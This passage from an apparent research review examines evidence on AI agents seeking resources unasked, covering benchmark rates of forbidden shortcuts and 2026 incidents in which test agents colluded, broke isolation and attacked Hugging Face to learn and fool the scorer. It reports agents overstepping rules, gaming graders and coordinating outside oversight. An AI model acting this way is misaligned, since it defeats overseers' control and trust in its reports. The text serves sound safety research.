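| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two conditions that permit the shortcut come closest to the test with the faster machine. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. Both conditions permitted it, so usefulness probably made the difference. This is the best experimental evidence here that agents sometimes acquire things because those things help with the task.

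Agents took a forbidden shortcut most often when they could not finish the task without it. Even then, they refrained in 173 of 210 runs. In one run, GLM-5.1 was short of credits, so it moved 500 from another team and explained that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The rate varied widely between models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, and the other eight models together in about 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases: the one with the cloud credits, one where the agent could override a maintenance control, and one where it could keep a machine running past its scheduled end. The remaining 13 cases came from four tasks, including the one with the processor quota, which is the purest example of seeking compute.

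This benchmark measures rule-breaking more than resource-seeking. In four of the seven tasks, the official route includes asking for a larger quota or more time. An agent that requests more processors through the proper form is seeking the same resource as one that borrows an account, but only the second counts towards the 5.1%. A low rate therefore suggests that agents tend to obey rules, but they could still have a strong tendency to seek resources when the rules allow it.

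### What the agents wanted in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour.

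| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

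Most agents had several reasons. METR roughly estimates that the scorer was the primary reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that the agents already had a way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, though she had expected to find that they were stealing answers. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to make an illegitimate answer pass as legitimate. But OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

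This incident meets most of the conditions for seeking capability unasked. Nobody at OpenAI requested the attack, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They sought access and information because they expected these to help. However, once an agent had joined the group, other agents suggested the attack in messages. Over 90% of the agents already active in the group took part, so their participation can't be counted as hundreds of independent decisions.

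METR used AI agents to classify the reasons and did not have time to check the results carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behavior. The figure of 97 is still decent evidence that interest in the scorer was very common, but small differences between the other rows don't mean much.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller case later that month. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence.

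AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, a situation much like the blocked condition in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told them to avoid such actions, because it had previously been unclear that models needed this instruction.

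Neither incident shows how often AI systems seek capability unasked in ordinary use. Both involved hacking tasks with some of the usual safety filters switched off, and people had deliberately given the agents a goal that rewards finding unexpected ways into computers.

### Four explanations

An agent that takes extra resources may be reasoning that they will help it reach a goal, seeking reward, acting out a role it learned from stories, or following its instructions too literally. These explanations can overlap. An agent that wants a high score still has to reason about how to get one, so instrumental reasoning and reward-seeking compete only as explanations of what the agent ultimately wants.

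Imitation is a serious possibility because language models learn from many stories in which machines fight to survive. If agents were acting out these stories, the behaviour should be more common in dramatic circumstances. Yet in *Instrumental Choices*, the number of cases stayed at four when the stakes were critical and fell to three under existential framing. Making the shortcut useless had a much larger effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and only one of these involved the shortcut. However, a model may suspect a test without saying so.

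Imitation seems a more plausible explanation for the behaviour in InstrumentalEval, where the scenario is a kind of story, and it may explain some of the behaviour in the incidents. Cotra describes agents pressing one another to make sacrifices "in a very human way", and models' training data presumably includes many accounts of teams that behave like this. AISI could not tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional test. An agent that thought the people it dealt with were fictional characters might treat them worse, but it could still be choosing its actions because they served the task.

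If literal obedience is the cause, clearer rules should solve the problem, and to some extent they do. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, where the official route was blocked, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, but so did allowing them to report that they were stuck. This suggests that agents took the shortcut partly because they lacked another acceptable way to finish.

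Most agents that took the shortcut had at least seen the rule. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to do its task. In 69 of these, the agent had opened the relevant policy or a document that set out the limits, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. Misunderstanding doesn't explain that pattern well. An agent could still be obedient in another sense if it treats the objective in the prompt as more important than a policy in a file. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 may have differed mainly in which instruction they put first.

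Most of the *Instrumental Choices* tasks can't be used to distinguish a wish to do the task from a wish for a good score, because the same shortcut achieves both. The two wishes called for different behavior at Hugging Face, where an agent that wanted only to do what its user asked could have reported that the task was impossible. Many agents instead worked for days on ways to fool the scorer, which is strong evidence that a passing score mattered to them.

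One reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete the task and found communication and concealment useful. This explains why the agents looked for help, but not why they would fake a solution to a task they believed had none, unless "complete" means that the scorer marks the task as complete, which is close to reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking alone doesn't explain how the agents treated one another. They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some risked ruining their own runs with experiments to learn something for the group. A few of these agents reasoned that they had little to lose because their chance of passing was already close to zero, but others still had large budgets left. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which might explain the habit, but METR did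 not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The mixture of narrower motives that Redwood Research describes fits these agents better than a single desire for reward.

Researchers could separate the explanations further by giving copies of a model different beliefs about what its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. If an agent takes extra processors only when it believes the grader will reward the result, it is probably seeking reward. If it takes them whenever they help the user, regardless of what it believes about the grader, it is more likely to care about the task.

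### Seeking resources and improving oneself

Nearly all of this evidence concerns resources, access and information. A borrowed account lets an agent run a bigger job, and knowing about the scorer helps it pass a test, but neither makes it better at programming or planning. Supporting the argument that AI systems will want to improve themselves would require evidence of an agent changing its own code, memory, training or successor because it expects to perform better afterwards.

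These studies offer little direct evidence of AI systems seeking capability unasked. InstrumentalEval has categories for hacking and self-copying but none for self-improvement. None of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* is about an agent improving its own code or training. The closest is a customer-support task in which the agent can save hidden notes for its future sessions. The notes could make later sessions more capable, though saving notes about unfinished customer requests is very different from improving the model itself. In at least one run, Kimi K2.6 was counted as saving such notes, after the official way of passing them on had stopped working.

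The agents at Hugging Face built up abilities that outlasted individual runs. Some sought general capabilities for the group, even when these didn't help with their own task. They shared tools and files, kept records, and invented ways to assign work and confirm who had sent a message. One agent passed its research to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. METR thinks the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. In the AISI exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

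These are real increases in what the agents could do together, and nobody asked for them. But they came from better tools and organisation, and METR doesn't describe any agent that retrained its model or tried to design a better one. By contrast, people assigned the work when the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their own code, and they assign it when Claude works on its successors at Anthropic.

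The scarcity doesn't show that agents lack the tendency, because few tests have given them a realistic opportunity to act on it. The design of *Instrumental Choices* would suit such a test. Researchers could give a coding agent either four repairs or four hundred and let it edit the software that runs it, without mentioning that possibility. Some edits would take an hour but speed up every later repair, and in a control condition the same edits would have no effect.

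An agent that improved its software only for the long job, and only when the edit worked, would be seeking capability as a means to finish the repairs. If it edited the software equally often in all conditions, that would suggest a general habit. If it kept improving the software when no work remained, that would be some evidence that it had come to value the improvement for its own sake. If agents edited their software in only about 2% of runs, as often as they took the forbidden shortcut when the official route was open, researchers would need around 500 runs in each condition to see ten cases.
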